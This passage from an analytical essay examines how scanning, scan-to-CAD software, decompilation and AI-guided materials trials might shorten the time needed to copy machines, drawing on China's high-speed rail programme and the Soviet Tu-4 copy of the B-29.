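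China's rail industry also started much closer to the technology it was copying than most artifact-only copiers do. CSR and CNR had 33 subsidiaries in 25 cities by 2004, and Chinese engineers had already run a train of their own at 321 km/h. If the ministry had bought a few Shinkansen trains and told these companies to copy them without help, they might have needed only a year or two longer than they did with Kawasaki's help. Zhang's estimate of more than a decade would mean that Kawasaki's help saved eight years or more, but Zhang was talking about developing a train independently, which is harder than copying one.

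The size of the orders makes it even harder to generalise from this case. Suppliers could afford new equipment because they expected years of work, and the World Bank notes that few other countries are large enough to run such a programme. A country that received the same drawings and training but wanted only 20 trains would probably have made far fewer of the parts itself.

Later trains from Zhuzhou, a centre of the earlier Chinese research, don't reliably show what experienced engineers could do without the foreign makers' help, because Zhuzhou's engineers may have had that help. ChinaFile reports that Zhuzhou was shut out of the foreign technology transfers, but Lin and colleagues list CSR's Zhuzhou subsidiary among the four that received a complete set of train-making technology. Even if ChinaFile is right, CSR also owned the Sifang factory, so Zhuzhou's engineers could have learned a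 good deal from colleagues whom Kawasaki had trained.

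## Recovering designs by scanning and software

Kawasaki gave Chinese train-makers drawings of its parts. A copier that has only the machine must produce the drawings from its parts, and scanners and AI can now do much of that work. One example is a gearbox housing, a cast aluminium box 200 mm long with round seats for 62 mm bearings, a ring of bolt holes and an oil passage inside one wall. An engineer can recover its shape quickly, but recovering its tolerances is much harder.

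### Scanning the outside and the inside

A surface scanner measures the outside of a part without touching it. In fringe projection, a projector casts stripes onto the part and cameras record how its shape bends them. In photogrammetry, software matches points across photographs taken from many angles and calculates each point's position. Both methods produce a point cloud, a list of positions on the surface. Software then usually joins the points into a mesh of small triangles.

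A scanner can measure only surfaces in its line of sight, so one scan misses the side the part rests on. *GenCAD-3D* (2025) scanned each of its test parts in three orientations, then aligned and merged the results. Deep gaps are harder to scan. *EBuddy* (2026) describes a robot that helps to scan and repair an impeller, a wheel of thin blades, and notes that standard scanning motions work poorly in the narrow spaces between the blades. A surface scanner cannot measure the housing's internal oil passage at all.

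An engineer can measure the inside of a metal housing with industrial computed tomography (CT). The housing turns on a table between an X-ray source and a flat detector, which records an image at each of many angles. Software combines the images into a volume of tiny cubes called voxels, each with a grey value that depends on how strongly the material there absorbs X-rays. The software then finds the boundary between metal and air. One scan captures the complete inner and outer shape, which Dewulf, Bosse and colleagues count as a key advantage in *Advances in the metrological traceability and performance of X-ray computed tomography* (2022). A complicated part also takes hardly any longer to scan than a simple one.

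### Voxels and bearing fits

The width of a voxel is the detector's pixel size divided by the magnification. The CT machine at NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, has a 40 cm detector with 0.2 mm pixels, or 2,000 pixels across. If the image of the 200 mm housing fills the detector's width, the magnification is 2 and each voxel is 0.1 mm wide. The permitted range for a 62 mm bearing seat is often only 0.03 mm, less than a third of a voxel. Industrial detectors mostly have between 1,000 and 4,000 pixels on a side, and one with 4,000 would only reduce the voxel to 0.05 mm.

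The number of images needed also rises with the number of pixels. In theory, an ideal reconstruction from a row of *M* pixels needs at least π*M*/2 images, or about 3,100 for 2,000 pixels. At one second per image, 3,100 images take 52 minutes, although engineers often get acceptable results from fewer.

Software can measure a diameter more finely than one voxel because it estimates where the edge lies between neighbouring voxels and averages many points around the bore. Quality Magazine's *Additive Drives the Adoption of CT for Nondestructive Internal Inspection* reports uncertainties as low as 0.01 mm for some parts. An uncertainty that small would give a useful size for the bearing seat.

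A small error in scale can easily spoil such a measurement. If the housing sits slightly closer to the X-ray source than the software assumes, the whole model comes out too large but not visibly distorted. An error of 0.1 percent would make the bore 0.06 mm too wide, twice the permitted range. Engineers guard against this by scanning an object of known size as well. They can also remeasure the few critical bores with a coordinate measuring machine.

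### Dense metal

X-rays struggle to penetrate thick metal. According to Dewulf and colleagues, a 225 kV source can penetrate less than 40 mm of steel or 150 mm of aluminium, and a 450 kV source less than 70 mm of steel or 250 mm of aluminium. The empty housing is therefore easy to scan, but the complete gearbox is not, because from some angles the X-rays would have to pass through several steel gears and a shaft.

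Where too few X-rays get through the part, noise hides the detail. Even where enough do, the metal absorbs the lower-energy X-rays first, so the remaining beam penetrates better than simple reconstruction software assumes. This effect, called beam hardening, can distort the grey values and shift the apparent edge of a bore. X-rays that scatter inside the part cause further errors. Measurements of inner diameters and wall thicknesses are less certain than those of outer dimensions, probably for these reasons.

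Operators can reduce the errors by using metal filters, correcting the scan in software and choosing a better angle. In one set of experiments, orienting the part well cut the difference between CT and touch-probe measurements by 40 to 70 percent. If an engineer is free to damage the gearbox, taking it apart or sawing it open is simpler.

### One specimen and the permitted range

If the bearing seat measures 62.015 mm, the engineer still doesn't know whether the designer would have accepted 62.030 mm or 62.100 mm. According to Kaisarlis's *A Systematic Approach for Geometrical and Dimensional Tolerancing in Reverse Engineering*, copiers usually have fewer than ten specimens, sometimes only one, and conventionally set tolerances by trial and error.

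Having three specimens helps surprisingly little. Let their bores measure 62.010, 62.015 and 62.020 mm. The average is 62.015 mm and the standard deviation, *s*, is 0.005 mm. If the factory's bores follow a normal distribution, statisticians can calculate a range that contains at least 95 percent of them, with 95 percent confidence:

average ± *k* × *s*

A table in GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives *k* as 9.916 for three specimens, so the range is 62.015 ± 0.050 mm, about 0.1 mm wide. If the original drawing allowed a range of 0.03 mm, the engineer's estimate is more than three times as wide as it should be. For two specimens *k* is 37.674, and for thirty it is about 2.5. With only one specimen, there is no standard deviation to multiply.

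Even thirty specimens would show only how much the maker's bores varied, which may be far less than the designer allowed. The engineer can often do better by considering what the bore is for. It holds a standard bearing, and bearing catalogues recommend fits. Kaisarlis turns this reasoning into a procedure that searches the international standard fits for those consistent with the measured sizes and roughness of the hole and shaft. The engineer then chooses from a short list. The procedure works best if the copier has both parts, but one may be missing.

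The surface of a part gives another clue to its tolerances, since milling, turning and grinding each leave a recognisable texture and have a typical accuracy. Jamshidi, Mileham and Owen (2006), in *Dimensional Tolerance Approximation for Reverse Engineering Applications*, tried this on a car brake bracket. They measured a hole at 92.10 mm, saw that it had been milled and estimated a tolerance of ±0.4 mm. Their estimates exceeded the tolerances on the real drawings by an average of less than 30 percent. That is a good start for a hole that only has to clear a bolt, but they warn against relying on such estimates for sensitive parts, which would include a bearing seat.

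Wear makes the problem harder. If a bearing has slipped and enlarged its seat, an accurate scan will record the damage as part of the design. Inspectors usually avoid this by comparing the part with its CAD (computer-aided design) model. In *Closed-loop sweep planning for robotic 3D laser inspection* (2026), for example, a robot checks a 30-tooth gear for a worn tooth by measuring how far the surface departs from the model. Someone copying a machine has no model to compare with. One worn tooth would still stand out from the other 29, but if all 30 had worn equally, the wear would be very hard to detect.

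### From triangles to features

The scan of the housing is now a mesh of perhaps a million triangles, and nothing in the file identifies any of them as part of a bolt hole. To move a bearing seat by 2 mm, an engineer would want an editable CAD model made of features, such as holes (each with a centre, diameter and depth), fillets (rounded edges with a radius) and extrusions (flat outlines stretched into solids). Engineers still do most of the conversion from mesh to CAD model by hand, choosing each feature while software fits its dimensions.

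Machine-learning systems try to do the whole conversion, from a mesh, a point cloud or pictures to a short program that builds the part feature by feature. Researchers mostly test them on meshes or point clouds made from public collections of CAD models, so they already know the correct design for each part.

DeepCAD, from 2021, learned to reproduce sequences of sketches and extrusions. Its developers suggested adding point clouds as future work, according to *Extrusion Segmentation Strategy to improve CAD Reconstruction from Point Cloud* (2026). In 2025, CAD-Recode used a language model to write the CAD program, including dimensions, directly from a point cloud. *CADENA*, published in August 2026, introduced a system that adds one operation at a time and checks the result against the target shape.

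By November 2026 the best system had stopped asking the language model for most of the dimensions. Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues (2026), in *CADMAGEDDON*, split the work much as engineers do:

1. Geometric software analyses the mesh and gives names to the flat faces, circles, hole patterns and other shapes it finds.
2. An AI model looks at pictures and short reports, then chooses which named shapes to use and what to do with them, such as extruding an outline or cutting a hole.
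3. The software fills in the fitted dimensions, builds the feature and reports where material is still missing or left over.
4. The model adds another feature or corrects an earlier one, within a limit of 30 or 60 commands.

The AI model is Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized one that anyone can download, and it fits on a single graphics processor with 48 GB of memory.

### What the scores measure

The most common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the copy and the original share, divided by the total volume they cover together. A perfect copy scores 1. Chamfer distance measures how far points on each surface lie from the other surface. A newer measure, introduced with CADENA, checks whether the copy has the right types of surface, such as a cylinder where the original has one.

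Pavlov and colleagues ran their system, CADMAGEDDON, on five test sets and scored CADENA on the same parts.

| Test set | Parts | IoU: CADENA | IoU: CADMAGEDDON | Surface match: CADENA | Surface match: CADMAGEDDON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD | 300 | 0.949 | Over 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Fusion 360 | 300 | 0.905 | 0.993 | 0.896 | 0.973 |
| BenchCAD | 1,000 | 0.927 | 0.999 | 0.879 | 0.975 |
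| CADENA-Bench | 60 | 0.895 | 0.981 | 0.762 | 0.909 |
| MCB | 300 | 0.827 | 0.933 | 0.660 | 0.818 |

This is fast progress for three months. The parts in DeepCAD and Fusion 360 consist only of sketches and extrusions. Scores are lower on MCB and CADENA-Bench, which contain real mechanical parts such as gears.

A copy can score 0.999 and still be useless. Suppose the housing contains a million cubic millimetres of aluminium. A copy that leaves out an oil passage 6 mm wide and 100 mm long has about 2,800 cubic millimetres too much metal, so it scores 0.997, but the bearings would run without oil. If a bearing seat 25 mm deep is 0.1 mm too wide, the copy scores 0.9998 and the bearing is loose.

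In *ABRA-CAD*, Bharathi and Muthuganapathy (2026) report that removing a 0.2 mm chamfer (a bevelled edge) from a real part left the IoU at 0.99994. They therefore also counted how many recognisable features survived and how many copies matched the original's volume almost exactly, with an IoU within 0.00001 of 1. They tested their system on 748 parts, giving it different kinds of information to start from.

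| Starting point | Average IoU | Features kept | Exact copies, out of 748 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD file with exact surfaces but no editable features | 0.736 | 75% | 403 |
| Mesh | 0.864 | 73% | 102 |
| Three-view drawing | 0.744 | 13% | 0 |
| 8,192 points | 0.609 | 6% | 0 |

(The mesh has a higher average than the exact CAD file because the system falls back on a stack of slices when it can't work out a mesh's features. It has no such fallback for CAD files.)

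The point cloud did worst, although it is the closest of the four to what a surface scanner produces. This is partly because 8,192 points are very few. On a housing with 200,000 square millimetres of surface, they would lie about 5 mm apart and could easily miss a 6 mm bolt hole. A real scanner can collect millions of points, so this limit comes from the software. On the same 748 parts, CADENA produced only four exact copies from meshes, with an average IoU of 0.672, well below its scores on the other test sets. A system's score evidently depends heavily on which parts the researchers choose.

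Converting a clean mesh is already cheap. On a harder set of 23 parts, CADMAGEDDON scored 0.933 out of 1 on a measure that combines overlap with the number of separate bodies, holes and cavities. It cost $1.05 per part, so converting all 105,000 parts of the B-29 at that price would cost about $110,000. That covers only the AI model, and somebody would first have to produce the 105,000 clean meshes.

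### Clean test parts and used machines

CADMAGEDDON is designed for a clean mesh of a single part. It repairs small cracks in the mesh, but it does not handle scan noise or missing areas, and Pavlov and colleagues leave real scans and assemblies to future work. It also fails on some clean parts. It left out walls 0.7 mm thick, and it built at most two of the 51 through-holes in one part.

Real scans have defects that are hard to simulate, so *GenCAD-3D* came with scans of real parts for other researchers to use. Scanners are less accurate at edges, where the software has to detect the boundaries between features. *Filmsticking++* (2026) also reports missing areas and uneven spacing in data from a scanner with an accuracy of 0.1 mm. That is accurate enough for the outside of the housing but not for its bearing seats.

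Assemblies are even harder. A surface scanner can't detect where a bearing ends and its seat begins, and two touching parts made of similar metal can appear as one on a CT scan. Researchers are working on this, and Pavlov and colleagues mention a system called CADonatello that separates noisy scans into parts. For now, it would be better to dismantle the machine, clean each part and scan it separately, which requires people or robots that can separate press-fitted parts without damaging them.

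### Miscounted holes

A model that chooses features from pictures also has to see the pictures correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 leading models on 544 questions that most people find easy, about half of them visual or spatial. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent, often by one. Partly hidden objects were a common cause of errors.

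These are the skills a copier needs for counting gear teeth or telling which of two overlapping pipes runs in front. A gear with 29 teeth instead of 30 won't work. If a model had to make 50 such judgements about a part and had a 98 percent chance of getting each right, it would get all 50 right only 36 percent of the time. More reasoning doesn't help much. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, the share of visual question groups it answered with complete consistency rose only from 67 to 70 percent, while the share of mathematical ones rose from 55 to 98 percent. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

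Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so error rates on ordinary engineering pictures could be lower. Individual human testers got about 91 percent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on the full set.

The models also had no tools in that test, and measuring software can make up for much of the weakness. On BenchCAD, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.747 from pictures alone and 0.963 when it could run code to measure and check its work. In CADMAGEDDON, geometric software finds the circles and groups them into patterns, so the model doesn't have to count every hole visually. The software can also fail, as it did on the part with 51 holes.

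### Recovering a device's software

Suppose a small computer controls when the gearbox changes gear. Its program, or firmware, consists of machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. The maker's programmers wrote the program in a readable language such as C, and a compiler translated it into machine code, discarding their comments and usually the names of variables and functions. Decompilation tries to turn the machine code back into readable code.

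Conventional decompilers such as Ghidra use fixed rules and produce C-like code that is awkward to read. Some AI systems tidy that output, and others translate the machine code directly. Their results can succeed at three levels.

- The code can look right, with sensible names and a clear structure. Meta's LLM Compiler scored 0.95 on a measure of similarity between texts, but its evaluation did not test whether the recovered code would run, according to *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026).
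- It can compile, meaning that a compiler accepts it and turns it back into machine code.
- It can behave identically, giving the same output as the original for every input.

Decompiled code can read well and compile but still behave differently from the original. Suppose the firmware stores the oil temperature in one byte that can hold negative numbers, but the decompiler treats it as a byte that can't. The recovered code works in summer, but on a winter morning it reads −5°C as 251°C and shuts down the gearbox.

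*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) tests the three levels separately, on 640 compiled programs and five decompilers. One AI model judges whether the decompiled code is readable, and another gets up to 50 attempts to repair code that won't compile. Decompilers whose output compiles more often may be less faithful to the original program, according to *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026).

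Published scores for recovering behaviour are much lower than those for recovering shape. *SK2Decompile* (2025) reports a system whose recovered code compiled and passed its tests about 70 percent of the time on one set of short programming exercises and 60 percent on another. Those were the best results as of September 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the figures for late 2026 are probably higher.

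Even a much better score would leave a lot of work. If a decompiler recovered 99 percent of functions correctly, a controller with 500 functions would have about five faulty ones, and nobody would know which. The usual test sets are also easier than real firmware, because their short functions lack the custom data types found in large projects. But a copier who has the device can run the original and the recovered code on the same inputs and look for differences. Researchers have begun to automate this by generating large numbers of test inputs and feeding the failures back to the model. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) similarly has a model revise its code over several rounds.

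If a machine's controller uses a processor that anyone can buy, and its memory can be read out, a copier can put the same machine code on another processor of the same type without decompiling it into readable code. Decompilation matters when the copier has to use a different processor or change what the machine does.

Some makers prevent copiers from decompiling their software by encrypting the firmware and keeping the key inside the processor, or by locking the chip so that outsiders can't read its memory. Others build some of the machine's behaviour into the circuits of a custom chip, and photographing the chip's layers doesn't give a copier a way to make it. Engineers may then have to write new control software from what they can observe. That should be feasible for a gearbox, where they can record which gear it selects at each speed and load, but it would be far harder for a lithography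 machine.

### What is left for the other stages

Scanning and scan-to-CAD software mainly help with the geometry stage. Recovered firmware, like a drawing, records part of the design. CT also helps with the process and qualification stages. When a foundry casts its first trial housings, a CT scan can reveal hidden pores within hours, so engineers soon know whether a change to the mould has worked. Inspectors can later use scans to check finished housings against the CAD model. The control software of a production machine, such as a furnace, may also contain useful temperatures and times.

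Scanning and software help least with the materials stage. Grey values on a CT scan easily distinguish aluminium from steel, but they are a poor guide to which aluminium alloy the maker used. The engineers still have to find a supplier for the alloy. As with the steel gear, they also have to work out the casting and heat-treatment settings by trial, and run finished parts under load to see how long they last.

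## How much of the delay AI could remove

Software can already turn a clean scan of a simple part into a CAD model for about a dollar. Even if drawings took no time, builders copying a machine would still need time for materials, tools, trials and tests. The Tu-4's dates allow a rough estimate of that time because they separate drawing from building.

### The Tu-4 with instant drawings

The Kazan factory received its drawings about 10 months after Stalin's order and completed the first aircraft about 10 months later. A test pilot flew it nearly 3 months after that, 23 months after the order. If the drawings had taken no time and the later steps had taken just as long, the first flight would have come after about 13 months, in July 1946. CBS News gives rounder figures of a year of design and then a year of building, which would leave about 11 months.

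Drawing ten times faster would give most of the gain from instant drawing. Drawing took up 43 percent of the 23 months, so this speedup would have cut the time to first flight to 14 months.

The 13-month figure is a best case that holds only if everyone else was waiting for the drawings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet factories had the job of duplicating parts and setting up production while Tupolev's team took the B-29 apart. Some of that work would have had to come before the ten months of building even if the drawings had been ready on the first day. If it took *x* months, the first flight would have come after 13 + *x* months. That is 18 months if *x* is five and 23 if *x* is ten, in which case instant drawings would have saved no time.

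The Tu-70 airliner suggests that *x* was well above zero. It needed a new fuselage but took its wings and engines from a B-29, and it flew 17 months after the order. If the 13-month figure is right, Soviet factories built an entire bomber in four months less than the Tu-70 took. This is weak evidence, since the Tu-70 probably had lower priority and also needed drawings.

The table starts from instant drawings and then halves one later interval at a time.

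| Change | Months to first flight | Months to first accepted aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 23 | 33 |
| Drawings take no time | 13 | 23 |
| Same, and building takes 5 months instead of 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Same, but only preparation for flight is halved, from 3 months to 1½ | 11½ | 21½ |
| Same, but only testing after the first flight is halved, from 10 months to 5 | 13 | 18 |

If drawing took no time, building would matter most for how soon the first aircraft flew. Testing would matter as much as building for how soon the air force had an aircraft it would accept. Drawing accounts for a smaller share of the delay at later milestones. It took 30 percent of the time to the first accepted aircraft and 21 percent of the time to a fully operational force.

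To shorten the building interval, AI would have to help with the work done during it, which included obtaining materials, working out manufacturing methods, making tools and teaching thousands of Kazan workers new skills.

### Needing fewer trials

Engineers usually settle a material or a process in rounds. They decide what to try, make it, test it and decide again. If a problem takes *N* rounds, and each round takes time *d* to decide, *m* to make and *w* to test, the total is

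*N* × (*d* + *m* + *w*)

Suppose a copied turbine blade needs 20 rounds, each with two weeks of analysis, two weeks of casting and heat treatment, and a week of testing. That comes to 100 weeks. An AI system that did the analysis instantly would cut the total to 60. If it also chose its trials so well that it needed only four rounds, the total would fall to 12. In this example, reducing the number of rounds saves much more time than faster analysis.

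Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose trials. A program fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next trial by weighing settings that look promising against settings whose results are still uncertain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which automated equipment carries out the trial and the program uses the result to choose the next one.

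Language models can reduce the number of rounds by supplying knowledge that metallurgists already have. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026), a program searched a pool of titanium alloys for the hardest, starting from predictions based on a language model's knowledge. Over 20 runs, it came within an average of 2 Vickers hardness points of the best alloy after four trials. The ordinary method needed about twenty trials to get as close. The better of two language models helped significantly on four of the five sets of experimental data. But the program chose from a fixed list of alloys with known results, so the trials didn't include physical failures such as cracked castings or overheated furnaces.

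*Bgolearn* (2026) describes a search with real heat treatments. The researchers treated a manganese steel in 16 ways, varying two temperatures and one duration. Software then compared 2,487,121 possible schedules and recommended two for testing, which led to a steel that was both strong and ductile. The number of schedules is so large mainly because the researchers divided the temperatures and duration very finely. No metallurgist would have tried them all, but 18 heat treatments in total is still a small number.

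Building some knowledge of physics into the program also helps. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) reports on a search for the best heat treatment of a nickel-titanium alloy. A program with an approximate rule for how atoms move through hot metal came close to the theoretical maximum in about 15 rounds, while one without the rule had not done so after 30.

If a simulation is accurate enough, most of the rounds can take place on a computer. In *Numerical Simulation Informed Rapid Cure Process Optimization of Composite Structures* (2025), a program settled on a curing schedule for a flat composite panel in fewer than 40 simulated runs, while an older method was still fluctuating after 1,000. The factory would then need to make only enough real panels to check the schedule.

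AI agents have also begun to adjust production machines. *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026) presents a system that evaluates printed test samples to tune a 3D printer that fuses powder with a laser. The paper also cites an earlier system that monitored plastic 3D printing for faults. In one test, a part made with that earlier system carried five times the load of the same part made without it.

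But language models can be poor experimenters. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers shuffled the results they gave to AI agents, and the agents kept choosing the same experiments. An agent that ignores its results can still do well when its prior knowledge is good, as in the titanium search, but it would be little use for finding a rival's secret settings. Hur and Lee plan to pass the results through a statistical model first, so they can measure whether the results affect the next choice.

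### Finding a substitute material

AI has helped to find at least one alloy that performed well when people made it. *MATAI* (2025) reports tests of a titanium alloy from its AI system, which had a yield strength of 934 megapascals and a density of 4.41 grams per cubic centimetre. The paper rates it above TC4, the standard titanium alloy for aircraft, but it stretched only 5.6 percent before breaking, while forged TC4 usually stretches at least 10 percent. *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design* (2026) describes other alloys suggested by an AI agent, but nobody had made any of them.

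Engineers copying a machine usually need a substitute alloy that local suppliers can make, and it doesn't have to outperform every existing alloy. In 1947 Soviet engine-makers settled on a substitute for Nimonic 80 that did not resist creep, the slow deformation of hot metal under load. An AI system with today's metallurgical literature would very likely have warned them and suggested better candidates within a day. The engineers would still have had to melt each candidate and keep samples hot and under load for weeks.

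That comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the answer to the 1947 problem has since been published. The makers of modern single-crystal blades keep many of their casting settings secret, so an AI system copying one would know the general theory but would have to find those settings by trial and error.

### Guiding people's hands

Robots can't yet do all factory work, so an AI-directed expansion would at first depend on how well AI can teach people practical skills. The largest controlled trial of such teaching, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave disappointing results. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could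 also use the leading AI models from three companies.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, although chance could explain the difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

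So few people finished the main sequence that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. A more lasting finding may be that both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn this kind of tacit knowledge better from a demonstration than from text.

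AI guidance has worked better on short tasks. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 70 percent of first attempts at physical tasks succeeded with AI guidance, compared with 20 percent unaided and 29 percent with paper instructions. After one attempt with AI, people succeeded 67 percent of the time without it, so they seem to have learned something. The tasks took only about three minutes, though. The groups may also have been very small, because the success rate with paper instructions is exactly two-sevenths.

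*A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (November 2026) found less benefit. A camera checked the assembly work of eight people, and software showed them what to do. Full guidance gave the best overall scores, but guidance had no measurable effect on how long the work took or how many stages failed.

Newer systems are designed to correct mistakes as they happen. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes goggles with a camera that films the wearer's hands and a display that flashes a warning if the wearer reaches for the wrong tube. Something similar could help a machinist set up an unfamiliar job. It would help less with a heat treatment that nobody in the factory has got right yet, because the AI system would have no working procedure to compare the work against.

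### Furnaces, endurance tests and deliveries

Some delays would remain no matter how well an AI could think. Carbon takes hours to soak into a steel gear, testing a train bearing at normal speed takes months, and someone has to build and deliver a forging press before anyone can use it.

Running trials in parallel can reduce the time spent waiting on furnace cycles. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a project in which a team tested 30 catalysts side by side in two hours. Engineers with 30 small furnaces could likewise try 30 heat treatments in the time it takes to try one. They would still need further rounds to act on what they learned, and many copiers don't have 30 furnaces. A wrong command can also do much more damage in a factory than on a computer, since it can wreck the only furnace of its kind.

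Quick measurements can replace some slow ones. Hur and Lee plan to estimate a metal's tensile strength from its hardness, which is much faster to measure, and to order the slower test only when the estimate is uncertain. They warn that a hardness test can miss hidden pores that would make the part break. Their paper describes a plan and has no results on how much time this saves.

As with the gears, testing many machines at once doesn't shorten a full-length endurance test, but engineers can shorten a creep test by running it at a higher temperature. By the Larson–Miller relation, a blade that lasts 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 1,000 K should fail after about 8 hours at 1,100 K.

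A small error in the relation can greatly change the predicted life when the extrapolation is this large. If the right constant for the alloy were 18 or 22 instead of 20, a blade that failed after 8 hours at 1,100 K would last about 630 or 1,580 hours at 1,000 K. Extra heat can also dissolve the particles that strengthen the metal, so the blade may fail in a way it never would in service. AI could help engineers choose test conditions and spot early damage, but they would still need some full-length tests to know how far to trust the short ones.

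Better planning can sometimes avoid a wait for tools. Soviet mills had no suitable rolls, gauges or measuring tools for the B-29's sheet thickness, according to Military Review, so Tupolev's engineers worked out which other thicknesses they could use instead. AI could probably do such calculations in hours. It could also order a press as soon as someone identified the need, before the drawings were complete.

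A copier can also accept more risk by putting machines to work before testing is complete. If the first 20 copied lathes started making parts while engineers watched for faults, useful output could begin months earlier. But if the factory built 100 lathes a month and a bearing fault appeared only after six months of use, it would have about 600 lathes to repair. That risk may be worth taking with lathes, but much less so with trains, as the Wenzhou collision showed.

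### Scarce engineers or slow trials

People who expect AI to remove most of the delay can point out that the physical tests in past projects often took little of the time. The Tu-4's engine life had to rise from 25 hours to 200, which is just over eight days of running. The RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Rolls-Royce Derwent, took over eight months to get from its first run to passing a 100-hour test, which needs just over four days of running. Engineers spent the rest of that time finding faults, redesigning parts and waiting for new ones. Rolls-Royce had reached the same stage with the original in just over five months, so making and testing such an engine didn't have to take the 19 months that the copy took.

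Poor decision-making also caused delays. Military Review reports that the Soviet government approved the Tu-4's main specifications only in February 1946, eight months after the order. Engineers reportedly needed a general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. Tupolev's coordination was excellent for its day. According to Smithsonian magazine, his timetable filled a wall, and two floors of his design bureau had displays showing the progress of each major component and telephone lines to the factories. Software could track every part continuously and calculate within minutes what a late delivery would delay.

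Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much AI direction could raise physical output while people still did the manual work. Forethought expects workers to become about twice as productive, organisations to become about three times as productive, and the number of people doing manual work to roughly double, which together would raise output roughly tenfold. Delay would not fall tenfold, because twice as many workers can run twice as many furnaces, but each batch takes as long as before. The estimate for organisations is more relevant to delay, because well-run firms waste less time. If better organisation had cut the Tu-4's building interval to a third, and drawings had taken no time, the first flight would have come after about six months. That figure is very optimistic, since a firm can become three times as productive without becoming three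 times as fast.

Hur and Lee, however, write that "the physical experiment is the rate-limiter" for AI-driven science. As AI speeds up analysis and planning, experiments take up a larger share of the remaining time. Extra engineers and top priority had already relieved much of the scarcity in the Tu-4 programme, but it still took 33 months to deliver an acceptable bomber. Even with Rolls-Royce's help, China needed decades to make the Spey engine domestically. The five months for the Derwent V also exclude years of earlier trial and error on the engine it was scaled down from.

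*AI4X Roadmap* (2025) reports that self-driving laboratories have cut experimental cycles from months to days, but also that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to a commercial product. Someone copying an existing product can skip the part of those years spent finding customers and deciding what the material is good for, but still has to scale up production.

The two sides disagree mostly about *N*, the number of rounds. AI could remove most of the rounds if past engineers needed them because they lacked knowledge that is now in textbooks or misread their results, but it will need many too if nobody could have predicted the failures. The titanium and steel searches suggest that *N* can fall a lot when a few known settings control a property that is quick to measure. There is much less evidence of this for parts that fail after hundreds of hours, or for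 processes with dozens of interacting steps.

Past lags therefore probably overstate future ones, more so for airframes than for engines. For a project like the Tu-4, suppose AI cut drawing to one month, the materials and tooling work needed before building to three, and building to five. If drawing overlapped with the materials work and flight preparation took two months, the first flight would come after about ten months instead of 23. These figures are guesses, and they assume that a suitable engine is available.

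## Whether an AI-directed buildout would need to copy from objects

During the Second World War, Boeing and the US government gave two other American companies, Bell and Martin, what they needed to build Boeing's B-29 bomber, so neither had to take one apart. Soviet engineers had to copy the B-29 from interned aircraft. An AI-directed expansion of industry could start with similar help from manufacturers or with only their finished machines, and the copying lag matters far more if it has only the machines.

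### Who has the drawings

| Who is expanding | What they start with | What they still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The original maker | Drawings, suppliers, trained staff | How to run more factories |
| A licensee | Drawings and usually some training | Whatever the training left out |
| A buyer | Finished machines or parts | How to use them |
| A state under export controls | Finished examples, perhaps some documents and former employees | Most of what happens in the factory |
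| An owner who has lost the records | Finished examples, a few old papers | The missing steps |
| The designer of a substitute | A job that the machine has to do | A new design, and proof that it works |

A machine's original maker is in the easiest position because it already has the design. In April 2026 Tesla's China president raised the possibility of building humanoid robots at the company's Shanghai car factory, according to eWeek's *Tesla Eyes Shanghai Gigafactory for Humanoid Robot Production* (2026). Tesla would have to fit out the factory, but it would not have to copy anything. Fitting out a factory still takes time. The Soviet factory at Kuibyshev needed at least 14 months to fly its first Tu-4, even with complete drawings from Kazan.

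Buying a machine is simpler still. Dnistran reports in *Forget Tesla's Optimus* that Renault is putting 350 humanoids from the French company Wandercraft into a car factory. Renault can use them without knowing how to make one.

Most firms own the design of a whole machine but not the designs of its parts. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, which are precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Robot makers can buy reducers from specialists, much as Shenzhen's phone makers bought chips. If the specialists expand production, nobody has to copy a reducer. But they might hold back for fear that the boom will end, as it did for American arms makers when wartime demand collapsed. Robot makers might then copy reducers even if no embargo had ever restricted their sale.

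China's effort to build its own EUV lithography machine is the clearest current example of a state that can't buy what it wants. Such a state could also ask AI to design something different. As with the LUCAS drone, the designers could suit the product to local factories instead of searching for someone else's secret settings. A new design helps much less when the manufacturing itself is the hard part, as it was with China's WS-15 jet engine.

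### Fogbank

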